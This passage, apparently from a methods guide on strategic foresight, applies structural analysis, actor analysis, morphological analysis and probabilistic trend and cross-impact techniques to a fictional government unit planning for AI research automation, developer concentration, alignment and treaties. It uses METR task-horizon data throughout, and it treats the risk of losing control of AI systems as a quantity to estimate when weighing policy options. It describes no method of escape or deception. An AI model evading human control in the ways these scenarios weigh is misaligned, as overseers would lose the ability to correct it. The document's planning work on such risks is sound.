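| Influence of | on Automation | on Concentration | on Alignment | on Agreement | Direct influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Concentration | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Alignment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
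| Agreement | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Dependence | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | |

Automation scores 2 for its influence on concentration because a developer that automates its research could get further ahead of its rivals. Alignment scores 0 for the same influence because the group assumes that any developer could adopt a published method. A driver's row total measures how much it directly influences the others, and its column total measures how much it depends on them. Automation has the highest total on both, so a change in almost any driver is likely to affect it and, through it, other drivers.

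MICMAC adds indirect influence. Automation affects agreement through concentration, for instance, and the strength of that chain is the product of its two scores, 2 × 1 = 2. The chain through alignment is also worth 2 × 1 = 2, which brings automation's two-step influence on agreement to 4. Squaring the matrix does this for every pair at once. To get only the totals, the group can multiply each score in a row by the direct influence of the driver that receives it:

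- Automation: (2 × 4) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 4) = 16
- Concentration: (2 × 5) + (1 × 2) + (1 × 4) = 16
- Alignment: (1 × 5) + (1 × 4) = 9
- Agreement: (2 × 5) + (1 × 4) + (1 × 2) = 16

Concentration and agreement now score as high as automation, because both strongly affect automation and so indirectly affect whatever it influences. On these scores, agreement was as suitable as concentration for one of the workshop's two axes, and it is also the driver that a government can do most about.

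The tie depends on how the group counts influence, though. If the group multiplies by the matrix once more, to count three-step chains, automation leads again with 66 against 57 for each of the other two. The two-step totals also include influence that returns to the driver it came from, as when automation increases concentration and concentration speeds up automation. These loops make up 8 of automation's 16 points. Without them, agreement leads with 12, followed by concentration with 11 and automation with 8.

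Changing a single score can matter just as much. The group scored the influence of agreement on concentration as 1. Someone might argue that it should be 2, because a cap on the size of training runs would let rivals catch up with the leader.

| Driver | Direct | Two steps | Three steps | Direct, new score | Two steps, new score | Three steps, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 5 | 16 | 66 | 5 | 17 | 74 |
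| Concentration | 4 | 16 | 57 | 4 | 17 | 64 |
| Alignment | 2 | 9 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 37 |
| Agreement | 4 | 16 | 57 | 5 | 20 | 78 |

With the new score, agreement ties with automation on direct influence and has the most indirect influence through chains of two and three steps. The most influential driver therefore depends on whether the group rates one effect as weak or medium, and only alignment keeps the same rank throughout.

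MICMAC measures how much the listed drivers influence one another, not how much each matters to the outcome. Alignment comes last because it has little effect on the other three drivers, but it may matter more than any of them to whether people keep control of AI systems. A team that used MICMAC to discard the weakest drivers could therefore discard the one it most needs. The scores also don't show whether one driver strengthens or weakens another. An agreement would probably slow automation, whereas concentration might speed it up, and both receive a 2. When the group multiplies scores along a chain, effects that would cancel each other out count the same as effects that add up.

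Four drivers are too few for the tool to help much. Godet and colleagues find that a group normally fills in about 20 per cent of a matrix, but the unit has filled in 11 of its 12 cells because it chose four drivers it already knew were connected. The tool is more useful earlier, when a group has 50 or 60 candidate drivers and doesn't yet know which to keep. In a study of the commercial future of EDF, the French electricity company, planners began with 49 variables and ended with six key questions.

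### What the actors want

MACTOR deals with the people and organisations, usually 10 to 20, that control the key variables. The team profiles each actor's aims, projects, past behaviour and means of putting pressure on the others. From the profiles it lists objectives over which the actors may clash, and records whether each actor supports an objective (+1), opposes it (−1) or is neutral (0). Counting the objectives on which two actors agree or disagree shows where they might become allies or opponents. The team then weights the counts by how much each actor cares about each objective and by each actor's power, including power it exerts through third parties.

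The table below is a small version for the unit. The five actors, their positions and their power scores are fictional. The table leaves out how much each actor cares.

| Actor | Power | Automate research fast | Preserve the leader's advantage | Make outside alignment tests compulsory | Conclude a binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second developer | 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
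| Host state | 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rival state | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Regulator | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum of positions | | +3 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum weighted by power | | +7 | +2 | 0 | −1 |

Three actors want a binding agreement and two oppose it, but the opponents have more combined power, 5 against 4. If the host state merely became neutral, the balance would be 4 to 2 in favour. The analysis is therefore useful because it leads the scenario writers to ask what might change the host state's mind before 2032. The workshop's "Runaway leader" story could be written without saying which state was holding up the treaty.

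The regulator and the host state disagree about fast automation and about the agreement, and they share no objectives. In a study of the Paris airports, Godet and colleagues likewise found no common objectives between the airport authority and the state that supervised it. The second developer and the rival state agree on three objectives and disagree on none. This would make them natural allies, but a company subject to the host state's laws could hardly campaign alongside that state's main foreign rival. After counting shared objectives, the team still has to judge whether anyone could act on them.

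Planners have used MACTOR on varied problems. The EDF study covered about 20 actors, and Assontia Djoudji applied the method to 11 groups involved in development projects in Cameroon. Godet and colleagues allow two to five months for the method and admit that the information is hard to get, since actors are reluctant to reveal their strategies. They suggest comparing several sources, which will be difficult when the actors are AI developers, because the most important facts about them, such as how far they have automated their own research, are commercial secrets.

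The method also assumes that each actor behaves consistently with its aims. States often don't, so the table separates the regulator from the government that set it up. If no reliable alignment method exists, the table might also need a row for the AI systems, and nobody could fill in that row with much confidence.

### Three grounds for removing a combination

Morphological analysis is La Prospective's oldest tool. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky formalised it during the Second World War, and forecasters long used it for technology before La Prospective adopted it for scenarios in the late 1980s. The team splits its subject into components that are as independent as possible, lists the values each could take, and multiplies the number of values for each component to get the number of possible combinations. Six components with three values each and a seventh with four give 3⁶ × 4 = 2,916 combinations.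 Any value the team fails to list will be missing from every later step.

The team then removes combinations. In a study of infantry weapons for the French defence procurement agency, planners started with 15,552 theoretical designs. They used exclusion rules in MORPHOL and scores from MULTIPOL to cut these to about 50, and then to about 20 for detailed study. Ten years later, a working prototype of one of them appeared in public. The work can also be quick, as in a 1998 study for French maize growers that relied on morphological analysis and took only four or five working days.

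Removing combinations is the most delicate part of the method, because a team may do it for three different reasons and the resulting list does not show which reason applied.

A combination may contradict itself, but none of the unit's 16 does. A binding agreement is compatible with automated research, for example, because a treaty could cap the size of training runs and still allow AI systems to do the research. If the unit had added a driver for the number of developers within six months of the leader, the value "three" would contradict concentration, and the unit could permanently exclude that pair.

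A combination may be coherent but hard to believe. Someone in the unit might say that no rival state would sign a treaty while a foreign company was more than a year ahead. Ruling out concentration with agreement for this reason would remove 4 of the 16 combinations, including all those in which the government would have to enforce a treaty on a single dominant company. But the claim could easily be wrong, because a state that is behind has good reason to want a limit. In the actor table, the objection comes from the host state.

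A combination may also be left out because it falls outside the unit's remit. If another department already plans for a world in which AI research is not automated, the unit can leave out all eight combinations that describe such a world. Leaving them out does not imply that they are unlikely, and a different client would have to put them back.

Teams often fail to keep these grounds separate. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used morphological analysis to imagine the next thousand years, so that astronomers would know what signs of technology to look for on other planets. They describe their consistency check as a way to eliminate logically impossible or paradoxical scenarios, but a few lines later they say it also removes "unlikely" ones. They handle relevance more carefully, setting human extinction aside as beyond their scope while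 granting that the relics of dead civilisations could be the most prominent signs of technology in the galaxy.

The organisers of the Ottawa workshop also had mixed reasons. They left out human-level AI because they thought superintelligence would soon follow it, a claim that new evidence could overturn. Their preference for extreme scenarios is a judgement about usefulness, which new evidence would not affect.

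Godet and colleagues give an example of how excluding scenarios as implausible can go wrong. In 1990 and 1991, a group spent several months studying the future of the French steel industry to 2005. It used three yes-or-no hypotheses: weak economic growth, strong environmental constraints, and strong competition from other materials. The group's six scenarios covered five of the eight possible combinations. It had dropped the other three because strict environmental policy seemed a luxury in a weak economy and seemed to favour steel over plastics. The group then used the SMIC software to calculate a probability for each of the eight combinations.

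| Weak growth | Environmental constraints | Competing materials | Probability | In the group's scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.237 | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.200 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.164 | No |
| No | Yes | No | 0.147 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.108 | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | 0.071 | Yes |
| No | No | No | 0.056 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 0.016 | Yes |

The three combinations that the group had dropped had a combined probability of 60 per cent, and each was more probable than any it had kept. The planners asked why nobody had imagined recyclable plastics. The table shows that the group's exclusions conflicted with estimates from its own exercise, which the group had not noticed in months of discussion. It does not prove that the group was wrong about steel, because these probabilities are opinions too.

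### Making an expert's probabilities consistent

SMIC, the source of those figures, is a French form of cross-impact analysis. The team sends a questionnaire to more than 100 experts and can expect 25 to 30 per cent of them to reply. Each expert rates the probability of every hypothesis from 1 to 5, then rates it again assuming that each of the other hypotheses, in turn, comes true.

People's answers to such questions often break the rules of probability. Suppose an expert gives research automation a probability of 0.6, concentration 0.3, and concentration 0.7 if research is automated. The probability of both is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but both together cannot be more likely than concentration itself, which the expert put at 0.3.

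The SMIC program looks for a probability for each combination, 16 in the unit's case, so that the set obeys the rules and stays as close as possible to the expert's answers, measured by squared differences. In a simplified version that adjusts only the two conflicting figures, 0.30 and 0.42 both become 0.36.

The corrected answers are consistent, but they give the same probability, 0.36, to concentration and to concentration together with automation. This implies that concentration never happens without automation, which the expert never said. The full program uses more answers and would spread the correction among them, but it can only make an expert's answers consistent, and they may still be completely wrong. It would probably be better to show experts the contradiction and let them decide which answer to change, which is practical when a team runs SMIC with a group in a single day.

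Averaging the experts' answers can also hide disagreement. If half of them give automated research by 2032 a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the mean is 0.5, a figure that none of them believes. Godet and colleagues advise sorting experts into groups with similar answers, or by the actors they represent. They value an expert's opinion partly because it is typical of some group of actors, who will act on it whether or not it is correct. For example, a developer that expects its rival to automate research next year will hurry, which may make the expectation come true.

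### From probabilities to a strategy

Godet and colleagues want the final scenarios to cover at least 70 to 80 per cent of the probability, and they use its spread across the combinations to suggest a type of strategy. In their experience, about a third of the combinations usually cover 80 per cent. If those combinations are similar, the client can bet on one of them or choose an option that works in most of them. If covering 80 per cent takes more than half of the combinations, and the likeliest ones differ sharply, the client should keep as many reversible options open as it can. For the steel industry, it took five of the eight combinations, which suggests a flexible strategy. For the unit, flexibility might mean renting computing capacity for public services instead of signing a ten-year contract with the leading developer.

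The team can compare options with MULTIPOL, which scores each option on each criterion and averages the scores using several sets of weights, each reflecting a different policy or scenario. In a study of sites for a third Paris airport, Beauvilliers and Sainville/Santeuil ranked at or near the top under every set of weights, while another site fell in the ranking when environmental constraints had priority. An option with a high average but widely varying scores is risky. The scores do not show whether two options work better together or interfere with each other, so they are a poor basis for assembling a whole plan.

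According to Godet and colleagues, choosing a strategy needs no special method. They want as many people as possible to help explore the future but only a small leadership group to choose the strategy, partly for confidentiality. This is ordinary practice in a company. A government that invites developers, unions and researchers to help with the exploration and then decides in private should expect them to ask what happened to their work.

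### The charge of false precision

These figures look more exact than they are. The steel experts rated their beliefs on a five-point scale, and the program returned probabilities to three decimal places. The first-ranked scenario leads the second by 0.237 to 0.200, but two reasonable ways of turning a "4" into a probability may well differ by more than that. In the unit's matrix, a change of one step on a four-point scale was enough to change the leading driver.

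Godet and colleagues largely concede the point but deny that it matters much. They write that their tools do not claim to be scientific calculations like an engineer's for the strength of materials. A MICMAC ranking has no official interpretation, nobody should take it literally, and it shows a group's view of the world rather than the world itself. It is meant to make people discuss, in agreed terms, pairs of variables they would otherwise have skipped. They estimate that 80 per cent of the results confirm what the group already thought, and they see the value in the 20 per cent that are surprising.

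This is a good defence of the questionnaires and matrices. The unit's 12 questions brought out a disagreement about whether a treaty would help the leader's rivals, which the workshop never discussed. It is a weaker defence of the calculations that follow, since the group could have had that argument without squaring a matrix. It is also hard to reconcile with the rule about covering 80 per cent of the probability, because a client that picks its strategy by that rule is taking the figures fairly literally. The evidence that the tools improve discussion is the school's own experience of several hundred projects, with no comparison group.

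Godet has long cautioned people about the tools he invented. Futuribles, a French centre for foresight, quotes him on two opposite mistakes: forgetting that the hammer exists when there is a nail to drive in, and "ending up believing that every problem resembles a nail". He and his colleagues find the popularity of structural analysis almost worrying, because so many teams apply it mechanically instead of thinking. A team can guard against this with little effort by changing each disputed score in turn and recalculating. In the unit's case, alignment's last place is the only finding about influence that holds under all the changes tried here, and it would be a mistake to act on it.

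## Building scenarios by probabilistic modified trends

Probabilistic modified trends is the only one of the three schools that starts from measurements. Its two techniques, trend-impact analysis and cross-impact analysis, give analysts a range of figures for specific dates, which they can write scenarios around.

The government unit can't do this for all four of its drivers. An international agreement has no curve to extend, and nobody can measure how close researchers are to a reliable alignment method. Automation is more promising, but no long public series exists for the share of AI research that AI systems do. The unit has to use the best available stand-in, which is the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete on their own.

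### How METR measures task length

The figures come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI system six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. From the results, it fits a curve relating the system's success rate to how long the tasks take humans. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

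A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and an AI system usually works several times faster. The system also doesn't have an even chance of success at every task of that length. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

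The unit needs a growth rate and a starting point, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives both. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

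### From one trend to three outcomes

Trend-impact analysis begins with a baseline that assumes past growth continues. February 2028 is 24 months after the starting point, so the baseline for that month is 12 × 2^(24/7), or about 129 hours.

The analyst then lists events that could change the growth rate and are unlike any in the period the data cover. An ordinary chip shortage doesn't belong on the list, because the years since 2019 already include one. For each event, the analyst estimates the probability that it happens by a given date, the delay before the trend responds, the time until the effect reaches full strength, and the size of the effect.

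Suppose the unit lists two events. A supply shock, such as a war that stops exports of advanced chips from Taiwan, has a probability of 0.2 and halves the growth rate. Automated research has a probability of 0.3 and doubles the rate. In the simplest version, each event either happens at the start with full effect or does not happen. The two events are independent, and their effects cancel out if both occur.

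| What happens | Probability | Doubling time | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply shock only | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 14 months | About 39 hours |
| Neither event | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 7 months | About 129 hours |
| Both events | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 7 months | About 129 hours |
| Automated research only | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 3.5 months | About 1,390 hours |

The baseline figure of 129 hours therefore has a probability of 0.62. In working time, the three outcomes are roughly a week, three weeks and eight months. Reporting only the average would mislead the unit, because the average is about 420 hours, more than three times the most likely outcome, and matches none of the three.

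Delays before automated research takes full effect can greatly reduce the projected horizon. Suppose automated research arrives in February 2027, has no effect for three months, builds up steadily over the next six, and works at full strength for the three after that. The horizon then reaches about 234 hours by February 2028, instead of the 1,390 it would reach without the delay.

Analysts usually handle timing by simulation. In each run, a computer randomly determines whether each event happens and, if so, when, then calculates the resulting curve. After a thousand or more runs, the analyst can see how often the horizon falls in a given range. The 24 per cent chance of a horizon above 1,000 hours relied on the convenient assumption that research becomes automated at the start of the two years. If the unit's two events keep their total probabilities but are equally likely to begin at any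 moment in that period, the chance drops to about 3 per cent, because research would have to become automated within roughly the first three months for the horizon to get that far.

### The reading from September 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the model's launch to 3 September, seven months after the unit's starting point.

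By then the horizon should have been 17 hours on the supply-shock path, 24 on the baseline and 48 with automated research. A horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, is closest to the automated-research path. It is also slightly above the supply-shock path's figure for February 2028, so the unit can drop the version in which a shock slows progress from the start, though a shock could still come later.

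The reading does not prove that automated research has begun. If the true horizon in February was 20 hours, which is well within Cotra's interval, a doubling time of seven months would produce 40 hours in September. METR also changed its tests in between, adding much longer tasks for which the human completion times are mostly estimates.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human task times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would put the unit's baseline for 2028 anywhere between 56 and 297 hours, even if the growth rate were exactly right.

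Cotra's own forecasts show how hard it is to adjust a trend by judgement. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and set her 80th percentile at 40. By March she thought this forecast far too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours with four months of the year left, so her January forecast had allowed for faster growth, but not enough.

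### Which trend counts as the baseline?

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, which matches Faisal's figure. If the unit starts again from 40 hours in September 2026, the old seven-month doubling time gives about 215 hours in February 2028 and the new one about 1,060. The choice of growth rate alone makes this fivefold difference, before the unit considers any events.

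The better choice depends on why growth sped up. The LessWrong post links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Developers have devoted a growing share of their computing power to it, but that share cannot keep rising quickly for long, and the post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. If that is right, the older trend is the better guide. But AI systems may also already be speeding up AI research, in which case the new pace could last or increase.

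There is some evidence for this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by about 1.7 times, which is close to the doubling that the unit attached to its automated-research event. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate covers only one company in late 2026, while the faster trend goes back to 2024, when AI systems could do very little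 research on their own, so automation is unlikely to explain the whole change.

The unit could easily count the same cause twice. If partly automated research has already helped to shorten the doubling time to 3.6 months, the unit should not treat automated research as a new event that halves it again. Halving it again would give about 27,900 hours by February 2028, or nearly 14 years of one person's work. It would be better to keep the seven-month baseline and treat automation as the event, or to adopt the faster baseline and give any further automation a smaller effect. Either is defensible, but readers can't judge the result unless they know which one the unit chose.

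The shape of the curve is also an assumption. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing. That is sensible for describing the past, but the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so the fit is little help in predicting whether the trend will level off.

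Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI barely rose as human time went from 2 to 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Some of the past growth was probably easier than the chart suggests. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, Fithian's curve is close to a straight line, so this problem should matter less to an analyst extrapolating from 12 hours.

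### What 1,390 hours would mean

Cotra doubts that time horizons mean much once they reach several weeks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a project that takes one person a year is usually a collection of smaller jobs. If AI systems could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the others and keep making progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a large project well requires understanding the whole. Still, it suggests that research could become largely automated long before the horizon reaches 1,390 hours.

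Naam thinks the chart makes AI look too capable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as 16 and 9 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to test designers choosing tidier tasks than people meet at work, because they need answers that a computer can mark.

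METR largely agrees about the tests. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and has found that AI systems do worse on messier ones. For the November update it added tasks that depend on judgement, including one in which models designed AI evaluations for METR. None of the designs was good enough to use, although the best model had improved over the year. METR's Matt Putz said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

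The unit's driver is whether AI systems do more than half of the research at the leading developers. A long horizon on tidy tasks makes this more likely, but the chart mostly misses judgement-heavy jobs such as choosing what to research. METR's data do not support using 129 hours, or any other horizon, as the point at which automation counts as "yes".

### How one event changes the odds of another

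The calculation for 2028 treated the supply shock and automated research as independent. They probably aren't, because a blockade would leave developers with fewer chips for running AI researchers. Cross-impact analysis accounts for such dependence between events. In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward published a computer version of the method in *Initial Experiments with the Cross-Impact Matrix Method of Forecasting*.

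The team first estimates the probability of each event, then how much each event would raise or lower the probability of every other event if it happened. A computer then picks an event at random and uses a random number to decide whether it happens. If it does, the computer adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events before picking the next one. It repeats the whole process many times, and the proportion of runs in which an event happens is its revised probability.

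Many later versions make the adjustment through odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). If another event multiplies those odds by a factor r, the new probability is:

rp ÷ (1 − p + rp)

For example, suppose the unit gives concentration a probability of 0.3 and thinks that automated research would triple its odds. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.29, and the probability from 0.3 to 0.56. Multiplying the odds always keeps the probability between 0 and 1, whereas tripling the probability itself would give 0.9 here and an impossible 1.2 if the unit had started from 0.4.

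Dependence also changes the forecast for 2028. Suppose automated research has a probability of 0.1 if the supply shock happens and 0.35 if it doesn't. Its overall probability is still (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.35) = 0.3, but the two events are now less likely to coincide and cancel each other out. The probability of 39 hours rises from 0.14 to 0.18 and that of 1,390 hours from 0.24 to 0.28, while the baseline falls from 0.62 to 0.54.

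### A contradiction and three ways to repair it

Cross-impact questions also reveal contradictions of the kind that SMIC corrects. Suppose an expert gives automated research a probability of 0.5 by 2032 and loss of control a probability of 0.10, but says that loss of control would have a probability of 0.30 if research were automated. The first and third estimates imply that loss of control has a probability of at least 0.15 (0.5 × 0.30), which contradicts the estimate of 0.10.

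These answers imply that both events happen with a probability of 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, which is more than the 0.10 the expert gave for loss of control overall. The probability of loss of control given automation can be at most 0.10 ÷ 0.5 = 0.20.

The expert can resolve this by changing any one of the three figures. The smallest possible change isn't always sensible, though. Here it implies that people never lose control unless research is automated, but gradual loss of control does not need automated research. The last column of the table therefore assumes a 0.04 chance of loss of control without automated research.

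| Figure the expert changes | Original answer | Smallest change that works | With a 0.04 chance of loss of control without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss of control given automation | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Overall chance of loss of control | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Chance of automated research | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

All three repairs are mathematically sound, but each implies a very different change in the expert's view. An expert who lowers the first figure had exaggerated how dangerous automation is. An expert who raises the second figure had underestimated the overall danger, perhaps by thinking of loss of control without picturing the most likely route to it. An expert who lowers the third figure now thinks automated research is fairly unlikely by 2032, which affects every other plan that depends on it. The unit should therefore ask the expert which answer they were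 least sure of and why.

The same mistake can occur when working in odds. Suppose the expert says that automation triples the odds of loss of control, and someone applies this to the overall probability of 0.10. The result is 0.25, still above the limit of 0.20, because 0.10 is already an average over futures with and without automation. If the factor of three instead compares the odds with automation to the odds without it, the probabilities are about 0.15 with automation and 0.05 without.

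Even consistent probabilities for pairs of drivers don't determine the probability of every combination. The unit's four drivers produce 16 combinations, whose probabilities must add up to one, so the unit needs 15 separate figures. It has only ten, four for single drivers and six for pairs. For instance, these ten don't determine how likely automation and concentration are to coincide with a failure to find a reliable alignment method, which is the premise of "Runaway leader".

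### The OECD's four classes of progress

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., February 2026) combines a literature review, expert interviews and the usual foresight exercises with extrapolations of past trends. It presents four classes of scenario, each with two variants.

| Class | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human support | AI as a Narrow Tool; Simple AI Agents |
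| Progress Slows | Clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | Simple Robots; Socially-Limited AI |
| Progress Continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people up to a month | Forgetful AI; Digital-Only AI |
| Progress Accelerates | Most or all of what people can do, at least as well | Artificial General Intelligence; Superintelligence |

Hobbs and colleagues score AI in each class from 1 to 5 on nine capabilities, from language and creativity to physical manipulation. Variants of a class change these scores. "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", for example, are both variants of Progress Continues. The scores are useful because progress may be uneven, and a single time horizon can't represent a system that writes excellent software but can't use a screwdriver.

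Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolate task lengths for the four classes, using a measure like METR's at 80 per cent reliability. They say these extrapolations supplement the scenarios and help make them concrete. This is the first half of trend-impact analysis, in which the analyst extends a trend and considers faster and slower versions of it. They discuss what could change the pace, such as diminishing returns from larger training runs, but they leave out the second half of the method, which is to give these causes probabilities and calculate a distribution of outcomes.

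They attach no probabilities to the classes either, because they think the future of AI is too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict progress, and the evidence up to October 2025 did not rule out any of the four classes. Events since then may have ruled out Progress Stalls, which already looks hard to defend. Refusing to rank the classes is honest, but a minister who sees four of them may well assume that each has a one-in-four chance, which none of the experts said.

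All four classes describe what AI can do. In Progress Continues, one company might lead by two years or ten companies might be level. Researchers might or might not have a reliable alignment method, and the main states might or might not have signed an agreement. These are the unit's other three drivers, and they produce eight futures within a single OECD class. The paper's stated purpose is to give governments a baseline for thinking about the effects of AI, so leaving these drivers out is reasonable. But it would be a mistake to test a policy on AI control against the four classes and conclude that it works in every future.

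*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, also starts with the pace of progress, which could slow, continue or take off, but its five scenarios vary security (including whether AI remains controllable), adoption, the effect on jobs and international cooperation as well. None of these four added factors has a data series like METR's, so a team that includes them has to rely on the kind of judgement the other two schools use.

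### Probabilities without a track record

The main objection to the school is that its probabilities for unprecedented events have no basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but there are no comparable past cases for estimating the chance that AI research becomes automated. The 0.3 in the unit's table is somebody's opinion, and combining it with a well-measured trend can make it look better supported than it is.

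Such opinions can also change quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, defined as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A superhuman AI researcher is a much stronger condition than the unit's automated-research event, so they would presumably give that event a probability well above 0.3. If the unit used 0.6, the probability of 1,390 hours would double to 0.48, making it the most likely outcome instead of 129 hours.

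Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the judgement, as supporters of the method can point out. A government that spends nothing on preparing for loss of control is acting as if the risk were very small, even if it has never written down a probability. But this doesn't justify estimating the probability at 0.3 rather than 0.6.

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues offer a more useful reply in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022). Their method accepts ranges and other statements looser than a single probability. Each statement limits the probabilities that the combinations can have, and a computer finds the lowest and highest overall risk consistent with all the statements. They illustrate this with a nuclear waste repository, where an assessor would rather overstate the danger than understate it. For the same reason, they distrust versions of cross-impact analysis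 that use no probabilities, such as cross-impact balances.

The unit could do a small version by hand. Suppose its experts agree only that the probability of automated research is between 0.3 and 0.7, and that the probability of loss of control is between 0.10 and 0.30 if research is automated and between 0.01 and 0.05 if not. The lowest overall risk of loss of control is (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.7 × 0.01), or about 4 per cent. The highest is (0.7 × 0.30) + (0.3 × 0.05), or about 22 per cent.

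That is a wide range, and the experts could still be wrong about its limits, but it may be enough for a decision. If an emergency plan is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 3 per cent, the unit can go ahead without resolving the disagreement about automation. If the plan is worth it only above 10 per cent, the unit needs to know more, and it can use the ranges to decide what to study. Lowering the top of the range for automated research from 0.7 to 0.5 would reduce the highest risk to about 17 per cent, while lowering the top of the range for loss of control given automation from 0.30 to 0.20 would reduce it to about 15 per cent. The unit would therefore gain slightly more from studying how automated research could go wrong than from another forecast of when it will arrive.

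## Choosing scenarios that differ where decisions differ

Every school produces more possible futures than a team can use. The unit has 16 combinations and a simulation can yield thousands of runs, but a minister will read perhaps four or five scenarios. Teams usually pick scenarios that look different from one another, but these may not call for different decisions. Suppose AI progress slows in one scenario because a war cuts off the supply of chips, and in another because larger training runs stop paying off. A unit deciding whether to inspect AI developers might do the same thing in both. Two other scenarios might differ only in whether the leading company's safety methods work, and that could determine whether inspections are worth the cost.

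Decision-relevant diversity means differences between scenarios that change which option is best. To judge it, a team needs some options as well as the scenarios, and at least a rough idea of how well each option would do in each scenario.

### Three options in four worlds

Suppose the unit can pursue only one of three options. It can oversee developers by licensing and inspecting the companies that build the most capable systems. It can build resilience to misuse, for example by protecting hospitals and power grids against attackers who use AI. Or it can wait until it is clearer where events are heading.

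The table scores each option in four possible worlds. In the first, progress is slow. In the second, anyone can download capable models and many people misuse them. In the other two, a few companies keep the best models closed, and their safety methods fail in one world and work in the other. The scores are invented and out of 10, with each option's regret in brackets. Regret is how far an option's score falls below the best score in that world.

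| Option | Slow progress | Open and misused | Closed and unsafe | Closed and safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of developers | 5 (3) | 4 (4) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 4 |
| Resilience to misuse | 5 (3) | 8 (0) | 3 (5) | 4 (2) | 5 |
| Waiting | 8 (0) | 4 (4) | 1 (7) | 5 (1) | 7 |

A cautious team can choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is oversight, with 4.

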